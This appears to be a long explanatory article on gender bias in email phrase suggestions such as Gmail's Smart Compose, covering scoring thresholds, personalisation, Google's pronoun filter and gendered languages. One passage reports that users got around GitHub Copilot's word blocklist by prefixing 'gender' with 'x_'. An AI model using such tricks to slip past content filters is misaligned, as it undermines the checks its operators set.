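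The effect was much larger in diffusion language models, which start with a page of blanks and fill them in over several steps. One of these, LLaDA, by default fills in the words with the highest probability first. The model gave a 66 percent probability to a story's manager being a woman, yet only 21 percent of the finished stories had a female manager. The procedure was less likely to keep a pronoun with a lower probability, and the words it wrote before the first pronoun tended to make a male character more likely. When Che and colleagues instead made the models always take the most likely word, the odds of a female character rose roughly as the model's own odds raised to the power of 2.17 in LLaDA and 3.48 in a second model, Dream. An exponent of 1 would leave the model's lean unchanged, while an exponent of 2 would turn a 60 to 40 split into about 69 to 31.

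In tests on three older models, however, *Societal Biases in Language Generation* (2021) reports that beam search scored lower than sampling on several measures of bias, including how often gendered words appeared alongside other words. Beam search also produced shorter and more repetitive text. GPT-2 used 845 different words with beam search and 2,117 with one kind of sampling, and the smaller vocabulary may have given texts about different groups fewer ways to differ. These measures cover whole passages, so they do not contradict the arithmetic for a single pronoun. None of these studies measured amplification in a phrase suggestion system.

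### Which suggestions pass the threshold

The threshold can add a second distortion. When a model gives "him" and "her" similar probabilities, the two versions of the phrase split the available probability, so each scores lower. When it strongly favours one pronoun, that version keeps nearly all of the probability and is more likely to pass the threshold.

Suppose the user writes the same message about a nurse or an accountant, and only the split between "him" and "her" changes. Together, the two pronouns still have a probability of 0.8.

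| Occupation | Split between the pronouns | Probability of the likelier pronoun | Score of the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 95 to 5 | 0.76 | −0.35 |
| Investor | 60 to 40 | 0.48 | −0.43 |
| Accountant | 50 to 50 | 0.40 | −0.46 |

With a threshold of −0.44, Gmail would suggest "her" for the nurse and "him" for the investor, and show nothing for the accountant. With a threshold of −0.40, it would suggest only the nurse's pronoun. Users would therefore see pronouns mainly for the occupations with the strongest stereotypes. They would also see fewer wrong pronouns, since a guess based on a 95 to 5 split is usually correct.

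Length normalisation weakens this effect. The gap between the nurse's score and the accountant's is

ln(0.76 / 0.40) / m = 0.64 / m

Dividing by the number of words reduces the gap from 0.64 to 0.11 for the six-word suggestion, and would reduce it to 0.04 for a fifteen-word one. An ordinary difference in the probability of another word can easily outweigh a gap that small. For instance, the nurse's suggestion would fall to the accountant's score if the probability of "want" dropped from 0.5 to 0.26.

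This protection weakens as the user types. Once the message reads "Do you want to meet", only the pronoun and the question mark remain to be predicted, and the gap grows to 0.32. Normalisation also leaves the order of equally long suggestions unchanged, so a threshold between the scores for the nurse and the accountant still lets a suggestion appear for one and not the other. Chen and colleagues do not report the threshold they used or test whether it favoured some occupations.

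Research on other kinds of prediction shows that a confidence threshold can affect groups unequally. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested programs that answer only when their confidence is high enough. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, they raised the threshold until the program answered half the cases. Accuracy rose from 65 to 75 percent for the group with the worst results, but from 77 to 95 percent for the next-worst group. In a test on hair colour in photographs, accuracy for the worst group fell, because the program was most confident about some of its mistakes. A high threshold would put male nurses in a similar position in the email example, because it would remove the uncertain guesses about other people but keep the confident "her". *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that a threshold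 can also leave under-represented groups with less help, because models tend to be less certain about them.

A phone keyboard with three slots largely avoids both distortions. A 60 to 40 split between two pronouns would affect only which one took the middle slot, and an even split would not hide either. The keyboard can still leave out a pronoun that ranks fourth, most likely "them".

### How a user's own mail can change the pronoun

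The small personal model that Google blends with the general one learns from the mail a user has sent in the past few months. At each step of the beam search, the server combines the two models' probabilities:

P_final = α × P_personal + (1 − α) × P_global

The weight α is the same for every word. In tests on real user data, suggestions matched people's writing best when α was 0.4. After Google added the personal models, the rate at which users accepted suggestions rose by about 6 percent in relative terms. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a test user has typed "Will this work for sm". The general model suggests "all group?", while the combined model suggests "artcompose?", a word from that account's mail.

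A user's habits could change the pronoun in the same way. Suppose someone who works mostly with women has a personal model that gives "her" a probability of 0.60 after "meet" and "him" 0.10. With α at 0.4, the investor message gives

him: 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.48 = 0.33

her: 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.32 = 0.43

The suggestion changes to "her". This user's personal model would have to favour "her" by more than 24 percentage points to overturn the general model's preference when the person is an investor.

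For the nurse, no user's habits could move "him" ahead of "her". The general model gives "her" 0.76 and "him" 0.04, so the personal model would have to rate "him" 108 percentage points above "her", when the maximum is 100. Personalisation can therefore change the pronoun where the general model is unsure, but it leaves the strongest stereotypes in place.

The word "investor" is also unlikely to affect the personal model's prediction. The personal model is an n-gram model, which predicts each word from the few words just before it, using counts of short sequences in the user's mail. Chen and colleagues do not give the length of these sequences, but in the example "investor" is nine words back, counting the full stop. The model would probably learn which pronoun the user tends to write after "to meet", so it would nudge a user with mostly female colleagues towards "her" for both investors and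 mechanics.

Sent mail also contains any suggestions the user accepted, so a system that suggests pronouns could learn from its own output. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, simulated this kind of loop with photo labels. They chose activities in which about 70 percent of the people were women. The first model labelled 90 percent of the people in those photos as women. After 16 rounds of retraining, with the model supplying four-fifths of the new labels, the figure was 97 percent. When humans supplied half of the new labels, it was 95 percent.

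In a similar experiment with GPT-2, the average number of quotation marks, used as a sign of repetitive text, rose from 2.5 to 5.7 over 13 rounds with beam search, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling. Smart Compose uses beam search, but users probably write most of the words in their sent mail themselves, which should slow any similar feedback loop. Because Google blocks suggestions with gendered pronouns, an accepted suggestion cannot add another "him" or "her" to the mail the personal model learns from.

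## How the pronoun filter works and what it costs

A pronoun filter can block gendered pronouns while beam search is building a phrase, or it can discard finished suggestions that contain them. Users never see "him" or "her" with either method, but what they see instead can depend on which one is used.

### Dropping a word or discarding a suggestion

Chen and colleagues write that the server can drop words during beam search if they are offensive or "otherwise undesirable for product reasons". When discussing gender bias, they write that they removed any suggestion with a gender pronoun. That sounds more like discarding finished suggestions than dropping words during the search, but they do not say which method Google used for pronouns.

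The invented investor message shows why the method matters. The user has typed "I am meeting an investor next week. Do". After "you want to meet", the model gives "him" a probability of 0.48, "her" 0.32 and "them" 0.08, which leaves 0.12 for all other words. A competing continuation, "you have any questions?", has a score of −0.62, and the search keeps only its two best candidates at each step.

If the search keeps only two candidates and the filter runs after it ends, "you want to meet him" and "you want to meet her" can take both places and push out a competing phrase. The filter then discards both, and Gmail has nothing to show. A wider search would have kept the competing phrase as a fallback. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as programmers type, has an optional filter of this kind for suggestions that match public code. Salva explains in *How GitHub Copilot handles data* that Copilot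 discards a matching suggestion and moves on to the next one in the queue.

If the filter acts during the search, it sets the probabilities of "him" and "her" to zero as soon as they come up. Phrases with these pronouns then take no places among the candidates, so the search keeps "you have any questions?" and "you want to meet them?" and can suggest one of them.

Which one wins depends on a further choice. Without the two pronouns, the probabilities after "meet" add up to 0.20 instead of 1. The server can leave them as they are, or scale them up until they add up to 1 again, which is called renormalisation. For every word w that the filter allows,

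P_filtered(w) = P(w) / (1 − P(him) − P(her))

For "them", this gives 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.40. The scores of the four continuations are then as follows, with higher scores closer to zero:

| Suggestion | No filter | Pronouns dropped | Pronouns dropped, rest renormalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| you want to meet him? | −0.43 | blocked | blocked |
| you want to meet her? | −0.49 | blocked | blocked |
| you have any questions? | −0.62 | −0.62 | −0.62 |
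| you want to meet them? | −0.72 | −0.72 | −0.46 |

With a triggering threshold of −0.50, the unfiltered system shows "him". If the filter drops the gendered pronouns without renormalising, the system suggests nothing, because neither remaining candidate reaches the threshold. With renormalisation, Gmail would suggest "them", even though the model gave it a probability of only 8 percent. Its higher score comes entirely from removing the gendered pronouns, so a cautious design would compare the original score with the threshold. Chen and colleagues do not report whether Google renormalises.

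The filter doesn't change the model, which still assigns "him" a probability of 0.48 and "her" 0.32 the next time someone types the investor message. Renormalisation multiplies the probability of every permitted word by the same factor, here 5, so their relative odds stay the same. The link between occupation and gender can still affect any word the filter doesn't cover, including gendered nouns such as "salesman".

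In the suggestions users see, though, the filter does what Google wanted. In the earlier example, "him" and "her" also had a combined probability of 0.80 after "nurse", split 95 to 5 in favour of "her". After the filter removes both pronouns, the same 0.20 remains, so the nurse and the investor get identical suggestions. In a real model, the combined probability would probably vary with the occupation, so the other suggestions could still differ slightly.

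The filter also has to suit the model's vocabulary. Smart Compose's English model treats each pronoun as a whole word, which makes it easy to remove. For its four other languages, Google deployed a model that builds words from fragments. In such a model, a fragment like "her" could also be the start of "heritage", so the filter would have to check the complete word.

A less strict variant cuts the suggestion off just before the pronoun and offers "you want to meet". The user then types "him", "her", "them" or a name. Salva describes a similar method in Copilot, which shortens some responses that contain email addresses or passwords instead of discarding the whole response.

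### Why Google chose removal

About 15 engineers and designers worked on Smart Compose. According to Global News, Lambert said the team had tried other remedies first, but none was free of bias or worth adopting. The team then chose the strictest option, limiting coverage. "The only reliable technique we have is to be conservative," said Prabhakar Raghavan, who had overseen the engineering of Gmail.

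Google did not describe the workarounds, so outsiders cannot tell whether they failed because they left too much bias, made the suggestions worse or took too long to run. For instance, a second program that worked out whom each pronoun referred to would have had to run within the 60 milliseconds the server had to respond.

Google already blocked expletives, racial slurs, and mentions of business rivals and tragic events from its predictive products, and earlier failures gave it reason to be cautious. In 2015 it apologised after its photo service labelled a Black couple as gorillas, and in 2016 it changed its search engine's autocomplete after an antisemitic suggestion. According to the Reuters story, Google also hoped that a reputation for handling AI well would attract customers to its cloud services, advertising and hardware. Nick Haynes of Automated Insights, a company that makes text-generating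 software, told Deseret News in January 2019 that misgendering a person can quickly erode trust in an entire product.

Lambert said that the ban on gendered pronouns affected fewer than 1 percent of the cases in which Smart Compose would have proposed something. Smart Compose saved users about a billion characters of typing a week. If the blocked suggestions were about as long as the others and users would have accepted them about as often, the ban made users type at most around 10 million more characters a week, or roughly one character every three years for each of Gmail's 1.5 billion users.

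People who often write about one colleague or relative would lose much more than the average. Lambert's figure also can't be used to work out how many of the blocked pronouns would have been wrong. The ban prevented few mistakes if nearly all of those pronouns referred to people whose gender was clear from the message, but many if most referred to investors and nurses whom the message did not describe further.

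Toni Van Pelt praised the decision in Mashable's article. Calvin Lai, a professor at Washington University in St. Louis who studies implicit bias, was less enthusiastic. He told Mashable that the ban "leaves it up to the user" to decide and seemed to be a way for Google to absolve itself or remain neutral. Leaving the pronoun to the user has an obvious advantage, since the user often knows the person.

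### Prepared replies at Google and LinkedIn

Global News reports that Google's rule also changed the list of possible answers in Smart Reply. Google can apply the rule to this list once, so it needs no filter during a search. Editors can also reword an answer instead of deleting it, for example by changing "I'll ask him" to "I'll ask them".

LinkedIn took a similar approach with its own Smart Replies. InfoQ's *Smart Replies for Member Messages at LinkedIn* (2017) describes how the system selects replies from a finite inventory instead of generating them word by word. Arpit Dhariwal, a principal product manager at LinkedIn, told Deseret News that the replies use only gender-neutral pronouns such as "their" or "you". The company does not collect members' gender, and it finds that using a member's profile name is more effective where one fits, as in "Thank you, Erica".

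Avoiding gendered pronouns works well in short replies, which usually address the person who wrote the message, so "you" or a name is enough. It is harder for Smart Compose in the investor example, because the investor is a third person whom the user's message never names. A neutral pronoun can also sound strange once the text has made someone's gender clear.

### Correct pronouns that the filter removes

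A filter that checks only for banned words blocks a gendered pronoun whether the system guessed the person's gender or the user already stated it. If someone types "My sister lands at six. Can you pick", the next word is almost certainly "her", but Smart Compose is still not allowed to suggest "her up from the airport?" Discarding the whole suggestion also removes "up from the airport", which has nothing to do with gender. Cutting the suggestion off before the pronoun leaves nothing, because the pronoun is the first word. If the filter instead drops "her" during the search and renormalises the remaining probabilities, the top suggestion could be "them up from the airport?", which is an odd way to refer to one's sister.

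The same happens when the user has already written "she" in the previous sentence. The Reuters story opens with a plainer case, in which Gmail might propose "you" or "it" after "I love", but never "him" or "her".

Google could exempt messages that contain a word such as "sister" from the filter, but the program would then have to identify whom the pronoun refers to. In "My sister is meeting an investor next week. Do you want to meet", the next word could refer to either person, so the exception might allow the guess about the investor's gender that the filter was meant to block. Mohamed AlTantawy, chief technology officer of Agolo, a start-up that summarises business documents, gave Deseret News another example. In "Andy and Alex met yesterday when she gave him the gift", a reader might take Andy to be the woman until learning from the next sentence that Alex is a great mother. Smart Compose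 has to suggest a pronoun before the writer has typed that next sentence.

### Keystrokes saved against wrong guesses

A rough calculation can test whether the pronouns would be worth showing. In this example, 100 users have typed "Do" and all want to ask "Do you want to meet" somebody. One version of Smart Compose suggests "you want to meet", leaving the user to type the last five characters, such as " him?" (including the space). The other suggests the whole question, with the pronoun.

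When the pronoun is right, the longer suggestion saves five keystrokes. When it is wrong and the user notices, correcting "him?" to "her?" takes four deletions and four new characters, three more keystrokes than typing the ending in the first place. Assume that one user in ten overlooks a wrong pronoun and sends it. For a system that always shows the likelier pronoun, with splits that match the real people in the emails, the results are:

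| Person in the message | Split between the pronouns | Keystrokes saved per 100 emails | Emails sent with the wrong pronoun | Keystrokes saved per wrong email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An investor | 60 to 40 | 212 | 4 | 53 |
| A nurse | 95 to 5 | 464 | 0.5 | about 930 |
| The user's sister | 99 to 1 | 493 | 0.1 | about 4,900 |

In the investor case, suggesting gendered pronouns saves 53 keystrokes over 25 emails, one of which misgenders the person it mentions. That is about ten seconds for someone who types five characters a second, and few people would accept the error to save so little time. In the sister case, the same error comes with about 16 minutes of saved typing, so a blanket ban is much harder to defend. These results depend on how often users overlook mistakes, but changing that rate would affect all three cases.

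If a system suggested "her" whenever a user wrote about a nurse, all the errors would fall on male nurses, and every user would see the same stereotype. Counting only keystrokes and errors leaves out this harm and makes "her" look like a reasonable suggestion.

The calculation also suggests that Google could have dropped the pronoun and still saved users most of the typing. Compared with no suggestion, the full question about the investor would save the 100 users 1,712 keystrokes. The shorter "you want to meet" would save 1,500, or 88 percent of that, without guessing anyone's gender. The extra typing a filter causes therefore depends heavily on whether it removes only the pronoun or the whole suggestion, and Google has not said how much of a blocked suggestion it keeps.

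### How people judge replies that assume a gender

Counting saved keystrokes overstates the benefit of suggestions because it leaves out the time people spend reading them. Robertson, Olteanu and colleagues (2021), in *I Can't Reply with That*, cite earlier studies in which the time people spent evaluating suggestions sometimes cancelled out the gain in writing speed. They also warn that people who see a system make an inappropriate suggestion may stop using it, even if it is useful. The harm from a single bad pronoun could therefore far outweigh the benefit of the few characters it was supposed to save.

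Robertson and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, wanted to find out when suggested email replies cause problems. They first interviewed 15 employees at a large technology company. One called it "problematic" to assume someone's gender, and most of the specific examples of biased suggestions that interviewees gave involved incorrect pronouns.

The researchers then wrote 132 pairs of an email and a reply, covering seven categories of potential problems. They varied who sent the email, such as a friend or a supervisor, and whether it included a greeting and a closing. In one gender-assuming pair, the sender feels unwell and plans to go to the doctor's office, and the reply is "Let me know what he says." Through an online platform, 259 people in North America gave 9,504 ratings of how appropriate, professional, polite, positive and sufficient the replies were. Participants could also edit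 a reply and explain the change.

The replies that assumed a gender generally scored higher than the confusing, impolite, unprofessional or emotionally jarring ones, and judges were more willing to send them unchanged. But judges expressed concern about an assumed gender in more than 80 of the explanations they wrote for their edits. One judge asked how the writer could know that the person was a "she". Another thought the reply about the doctor was fine but made it neutral anyway.

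The 80 objections amount to only roughly 6 percent of the ratings in this category, since each category had 18 to 20 pairs and each pair received 72 ratings. The true share of people who minded is probably higher, because explanations were optional and judges gave one for only 28 percent of their edits. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that the share could also be too high, because some judges may have given the answers they thought society expected.

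This result matters for detecting such problems because developers often measure the quality of suggestions by how many users click on them. By that measure, "Let me know what he says" might look like a success, since most people would send it and those who objected would ignore it. Google found its investor problem, which acceptance rates might never have revealed, because an employee noticed a particular sentence.

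The experiment cannot show how often a real system would make these assumptions. Most of the replies came from a commercial email service, but the researchers created the gender-assuming ones by inserting gendered words, for example by changing "I hope you like it" to "I hope he likes it". The judges were also reading about strangers. Someone replying to a friend might know that the friend's doctor is a man, and would then have no reason to object to "he".

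### When a word filter blocks too much

Smart Compose's filter removes pronouns from suggestions but lets users write whatever they like. GitHub Copilot shows what can happen when a filter also checks the user's own text. In *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, a discussion on GitHub's user forum, a programmer reported that Copilot stopped making suggestions in code that contained words such as "gender" or "sex". The programmer called this a bug because it was unexpected and undocumented, and guessed that GitHub wanted to avoid embarrassing suggestions. Others described the same problem, including one who worked in the fashion industry, where software routinely has to record a customer's age and gender.

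Evidence from outside the forum makes the reports credible. NYU's *Banned* describes how Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at the university, found a coded list of 1,170 words in Copilot. The list kept the tool from responding to or producing offensive terms, but it also contained "Israel", "Palestine", "communist" and "liberal". Dolan-Gavitt called it "really just a list of bad words" and thought some entries were there to spare the company embarrassment. The article does not mention "gender", so it does not confirm that the word was on the list.

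Salva's description of Copilot helps explain why one word could stop its suggestions. Copilot checks the prompt, which can include code from the open file and related files, for toxic language before sending it to the model, then checks the model's response. If the first check finds a banned word, the model never runs, and the programmer gets no suggestion, even for a line unrelated to gender. A phrase suggestion system with a pronoun filter built this way would stop making suggestions to anyone who had typed "she" earlier in an email.

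It is unclear whether Copilot still blocks the word "gender". According to a July 2026 copy of GitHub's *Application card*, content filters still check suggestions for harmful, offensive or insecure content. The card does not list any blocked words or mention "gender". The forum users got around the block by disguising the word, for instance by putting "x_" in front of it. Such a list is a crude way to control what a model produces, because it blocks a clothing retailer's database but misses a word with two extra characters.

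Google's rule is much narrower. It covers a handful of pronouns and applies only to what the system suggests, so users can always type the missing word. Both companies still ran into the limitation that a list of words contains no information about why someone is using them.

### Whether the rule still applies in 2026

Google does not currently say publicly whether it still blocks gendered pronouns in Smart Compose. Its help page *Use Smart Compose in Gmail*, in a copy from August 2026, says that language models "can also reflect human cognitive biases" and promises research on the problem, but does not mention pronouns. *Use Smart Compose and Smart Reply*, which covers Google Docs and similar programs, and the help page for Smart Compose in Google Chat include the same general note.

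Deseret News quoted almost the same note from Google's help pages in January 2019, weeks after the company had described the ban to Reuters. The ban was certainly in force then, so the note's vagueness does not mean that Google has since dropped the rule.

The best evidence for the rule is old. Lambert confirmed it in 2018, and Chen and colleagues described it in 2019. Robertson and colleagues wrote in 2021 that Gmail was suppressing gendered pronouns, but they cited another source and did not report testing it themselves.

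An outsider could test whether the filter is still in place by typing the investor message into Gmail. If Gmail suggested "him", the rule would be gone or no longer complete, but a lack of suggestion would be inconclusive, because the filter, a retrained model or a score below the threshold could each explain it.

Smart Reply's part of the rule is even harder to trace because Google has replaced much of the product. In January 2026, Google introduced Suggested Replies as an update to Smart Replies. The new feature uses Gemini, Google's family of large language models. For paying customers, it drafts a personalised message in the user's tone, with details from earlier emails. Google could once remove a pronoun by editing a prepared list, but with replies written for each email, it would need to filter the output or use a model that makes fewer assumptions. In an August 2026 copy of the help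 page for Suggested Replies, Google warns of "inaccurate or inappropriate information" and does not mention a rule about pronouns.

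## Gender assumptions that a pronoun filter misses

A phrase suggestion system that never suggests "him" or "her" can still suggest "salesman", "sir" or "your wife". In Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese, which Smart Compose also supports, an article or the last letter of an adjective can also imply a person's gender.

### Gendered words in English

In 2018, Google's and Apple's keyboards completed "police" to "policeman" and "sales" to "salesman", according to Global News. A pronoun filter would allow both. Blocking a longer list of words would catch them, and the system could often suggest a neutral replacement such as "police officer" instead of leaving a gap. But it would also block "salesman" when the user has just written "he" or is typing the title *Death of a Salesman*. Someone would have to add each job title to the list separately, because a rule against words ending in "man"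 would also block "human" and "German".

Google had a similar problem with Google Docs, its word processor. In March 2022, Google (2022) announced a feature that recommended more inclusive wording for text users had already typed. That April, The Washington Times (2022) reported that the feature proposed "police officers" for "policeman" and an equivalent of "stay-at-home spouse" for "housewife". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 177* records complaints that it also flagged "landlord" and "motherboard". A filter that searched for gendered words inside longer ones would wrongly flag "motherboard", which is a computer part. Within weeks of the launch, Google was pausing the feature.

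First names are harder to filter with a list. "Will", "Mark", "Grace" and "May" are also ordinary words, so a crude list would stop Smart Compose from suggesting "Will you be there?" A name's gender can also vary by country. Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in the United States. Blocking names would mostly remove useful suggestions, such as the name of a colleague the user emails every day. The general model probably suggests few names, since Google masked them in its training text, but the personal model could learn the names a user writes often.

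Forms of address, such as "sir", "madam", "Mr" and "Mrs", are few enough to put on a block list. Google cut greetings from the training text, which should make "Dear Sir" rare, but the system could still suggest a reply like "Yes, sir". Blocking these words would also block "Dear Sir or Madam", which doesn't assume a gender, and "Mr Patel" when the user has already called him that. Adding "miss" to the list would also block "I miss you".

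Kinship words can carry two assumptions. If a user types "Say hello to your" and the system adds "wife", it has assumed that the recipient has a spouse and that the spouse is a woman. A blocklist could remove "wife" and "husband" and leave "partner". If it also blocked "mother", it would remove "mother tongue" and "Happy Mother's Day", which Smart Compose could appropriately suggest in May because its model takes the date into account.

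A longer list therefore works best for job titles and forms of address. No list of gendered words would stop a system from describing nurses as caring and investors as decisive, because neither adjective is gendered in English.

### Why grammatical gender makes the problem larger

In a language with grammatical gender, every noun belongs to a class, such as masculine or feminine, and other words change their form to agree with it. For nouns that refer to people, the class usually matches the person's gender. Here is a short Spanish sentence with every word that reveals the nurse's gender in bold:

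**La nueva enfermera** está **invitada**; **la** llamo mañana.

"The new nurse is invited; I'll call her tomorrow" is "La nueva enfermera está invitada; la llamo mañana" in Spanish. For a man, it would be "El nuevo enfermero está invitado; lo llamo mañana." Five of the eight Spanish words change: the article, adjective, noun, participle and object pronoun. In English, only "her" would change.

Some of the five are not guesses. If the user has typed "La nueva enfermera está", the suggestion "invitada" agrees with the words already typed. If the user has typed only "Mañana viene" ("Coming tomorrow is"), the system has to choose between "la nueva enfermera" and "el nuevo enfermero" to mention a nurse, so it guesses the gender with its first word. A filter that cuts a suggestion off just before the first gendered word would still save most of the typing in the English investor example, but here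 it would leave no suggestion.

The investor message is easier to handle in Spanish because a user has to write "un inversor" or "una inversora", so the system can match the pronoun in its follow-up question to the noun. The pronoun can still be wrong, because many writers use the masculine form when they don't know a person's gender.

A phrase can also mark the writer's own gender, which almost never happens in English. In Portuguese, men traditionally say "obrigado" for "thank you" and women say "obrigada". In French, "I'm sorry" is "je suis désolé" when a man writes it and "je suis désolée" when a woman does. A filter that removed every such form would remove two of the most useful phrases in email.

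A user's own mail could help here. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the general model gives "obrigado" a probability of 0.6 and "obrigada" 0.3, while the personal model of a woman who always writes "obrigada" gives them 0 and 0.9. If Google blends the two in Portuguese with the weight of 0.4 that worked best in its tests, the result is

obrigado: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

obrigada: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54

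The system would then suggest the right form. A woman with a new account and no sent mail would still see "obrigado".

### Why the English list does not translate

Translating the banned pronouns is a poor way to extend the filter to other languages, because the translated words are used differently from the English ones. Spanish "la" means "her" in "la llamo" ("I call her") but "the" in "la reunión" ("the meeting"), so banning it would severely limit what the system could suggest. Italian "lei" means "she" but is also the polite word for "you". French "lui" can mean "to him" or "to her".

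Spanish doesn't need a filter for some of the pronoun problems that occur in English. "Su" means both "his" and "her", and writers usually leave out the subject pronoun, so "Is she coming?" is "¿Viene?"

A rule based on word endings would fail too. "Periodista" ("journalist") ends in "a" whether the journalist is a man or a woman, and the adverb "mañana" ("tomorrow") ends in "a" but doesn't indicate gender.

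Spanish nouns for objects also have grammatical gender, so the same pronouns can stand for people and things. For *Sesgos lingüísticos y estilo digital en las respuestas inteligentes de Gmail*, Von Stecher (2026) collected 240 Spanish Smart Replies between April and July 2025 by sending 80 work emails to a new Gmail account in Buenos Aires. The replies included "Aquí lo tienes" and "Aquí la tienes", which both mean "Here it is", and "Ya la envié" ("I already sent it"). Google's 2018 rule covered Smart Reply, yet these replies contain "lo" and "la", which can also mean "him" and "her".

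So Google was not blocking "lo" and "la" outright in Spanish replies by 2025. Von Stecher was studying regional vocabulary, not gender. The pronouns in these examples stand for things such as documents, so they do not show whether Gmail would use the same words for a person.

### Predictive keyboards in Spanish

The closest evidence on phrase suggestions in a gendered language comes from *Sexismo lingüístico 2.0* (Pedriel and Uzcudun, 2019), an undergraduate thesis at the Universidad de San Andrés in Argentina. Pedriel and Uzcudun typed 102 word stems into three Android phones and three iPhones, after resetting the keyboards so that typing history would not affect the results. Each stem ended just before the part that marks gender, as in "enfermer-", which can become "enfermero" or "enfermera".

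The six phones gave 234 completions for 39 job titles and similar roles, of which 181 were masculine, 43 were feminine and 10 were neither. All six completed the stems for "engineer", "doctor" and "lawyer" with the masculine form and the stem for "nurse" with the feminine. They split three to three on "secretary", and five of the six made "psychologist" feminine. The thesis contrasts the masculine "médico" (doctor) and "abogado" (lawyer) with Argentine figures for 2016, when women made up 74 percent of medical graduates and 60 percent of law graduates.

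Part of the masculine majority comes from grammar. Spanish uses the masculine for mixed groups and often for unknown people, and "médico" is also the adjective "medical". Neither fact explains "enfermera", since a keyboard that always defaulted to the masculine would have produced "enfermero". The feminine count is slightly too high because it includes six completions to "modista" ("dressmaker"), a word that can also refer to a man.

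The phones also defaulted to a gender when completing words for relatives. All six completed the stem for a parent-in-law to "suegra" ("mother-in-law") and the stem for a grandchild to "nieto" ("grandson"). The words were typed alone, without a sentence around them, and a keyboard shows other options beside its first choice, so the test is better evidence of the keyboards' defaults than of what people end up writing.

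Stereotypes about jobs also overlap between languages. *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* (2019) scored how strongly the embeddings of occupation words leaned male or female in English and Spanish. The English and Spanish scores had a correlation of 0.45, and "nurse" and "mathematician" each leaned the same way in both languages. The paper calls this correlation strong, though at 0.45 the scores can still differ considerably between the two languages.

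### Tests of language models in German and Italian

Two recent studies tested language models in gendered languages. Neither tested email suggestions, and Smart Compose does not work in German.

*GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) tested seven models on German sentences about people in 60 occupations. One sentence begins "Die Tierärztin sagte, dass" ("The female vet said that") and has a gap for the pronoun. The researchers tried four pronouns in the gap: "er" ("he"), "sie" ("she") and two newer gender-neutral pronouns, "xier" and "en". They counted the most probable one as the model's answer.

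Given only this sentence, the models almost always matched "er" to masculine nouns and "sie" to feminine ones. They almost never chose a neutral pronoun for a gender-neutral noun. The researchers then added an opening sentence that used the right pronoun, followed by up to five sentences about a second person with a different pronoun. Averaged over all versions, accuracy was 66.5 percent for "er", 63.2 percent for "sie", 66.7 percent for "xier" and 23.5 percent for "en". The difference between "er" and "sie" was not statistically significant. In most errors, the models repeated the other person's pronoun. Three human checkers made no mistakes on a sample of 600.

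Occupational stereotypes had little effect. The models favoured a masculine pronoun for hairdressers and a feminine one for stockbrokers, the opposite of the stereotypes, and the occupations with the strongest preference varied by grammatical case. Mewes and colleagues attribute this to the nouns and articles, which repeatedly indicate the person's gender.

That explanation is convincing for pronouns, but the test supplied the noun, so the models never had to choose between "Tierarzt" and "Tierärztin". A suggestion system has to make that choice when it is the first to mention a vet. The researchers also left out chat models and used constructed sentences instead of natural text.

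*An Empirical Investigation of Gender Stereotype Representation in Large Language Models* (Giachino, Rondina and colleagues, 2025) used six Italian job words that have the same form for men and women, arranged in three pairs of a senior and a junior role. In one prompt, a manager and an assistant spoke on the phone because "lei" ("she") was late for the morning shift. The model had to identify who was late, although "lei" could refer to either person.

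The researchers made 60 versions of five basic prompts by using both pronouns, both orders of the jobs and all three job pairs. They sent each version 30 times to GPT-4o mini and 30 times to Gemini 1.5 Flash, which produced 3,600 answers. They excluded fewer than 2 percent of the answers as too vague. The table shows how often each model chose the senior person.

| Senior and junior role | Gemini, "he" | Gemini, "she" | GPT-4o mini, "he" | GPT-4o mini, "she" |
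|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager and assistant | 69% | 0% | 94% | 3% |
| Principal and teacher | 36% | 0% | 32% | 7% |
| Chef and sous-chef | 54% | 7% | 62% | 11% |

A model that ignored gender would have the same figure for "he" and "she" in each row. Both models nearly always matched "she" to the junior person. Their results for "he" were less uniform, and they usually matched even "he" to the teacher rather than the principal.

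The prompts asked for a short answer to discourage evasion, so the models had little room to say that the sentence was ambiguous. Three of the five basic prompts also contain a masculine plural participle, such as "incontrati" ("met"). Italian uses this form for any group that includes a man, so it suggests that "she" met a man but doesn't show which job he had. Both models are old, and three pairs of jobs are too few to represent a workforce.

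The German and Italian results are both consistent with models following grammar where it marks a person's gender and relying on stereotypes where it doesn't. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they cannot confirm this explanation. If it is correct, Italian words like "manager" and "assistente" need as much care as "investor" does in English.

### A different net for each language

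Shortly before Smart Compose gained four new languages, Google's Prabhakar Raghavan told Reuters that "the net of inappropriateness has to cover something different" in each language, and that the work needed a lot of human oversight. Global News reported that Google's AI ethics team had developed tests for new biases. It also reported that a spam and abuse team looked for embarrassing suggestions the way a hacker or journalist might, and that workers outside the United States looked for local cultural problems.

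Even one language may need several filters, because the same word can mean different things in different regions. *BERTIN* (2022), which describes a Spanish language model, gives the example of "coger", which is the normal verb for catching a bus in Spain but means "to have sex" in most of Latin America.

Google has not explained how it adapted the pronoun rule to the four new languages. Chen and colleagues describe the single model that serves them and its training data, which ranged from 1 billion messages in Italian to 4 billion in Spanish, but they do not describe a separate pronoun rule for any of the languages. Google's help page does not mention one either. Google did treat gendered nouns as a problem in Google Translate. In December 2018, Fortune (2018) reported that Translate had begun to show both the feminine and the masculine form when translating some English words into the same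 four languages.

A workable filter for these languages would probably have to check whether the user has already specified the person's gender. It would allow "invitada" after "La nueva enfermera está", where the user has written that the nurse is a woman, but block "la nueva enfermera" after "Mañana viene". As with an English exception for "sister", the program would have to work out which person each word describes. The German models often failed at this when a second person was mentioned, and work emails often mention several people.

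## Reducing the bias in the model or offering several options

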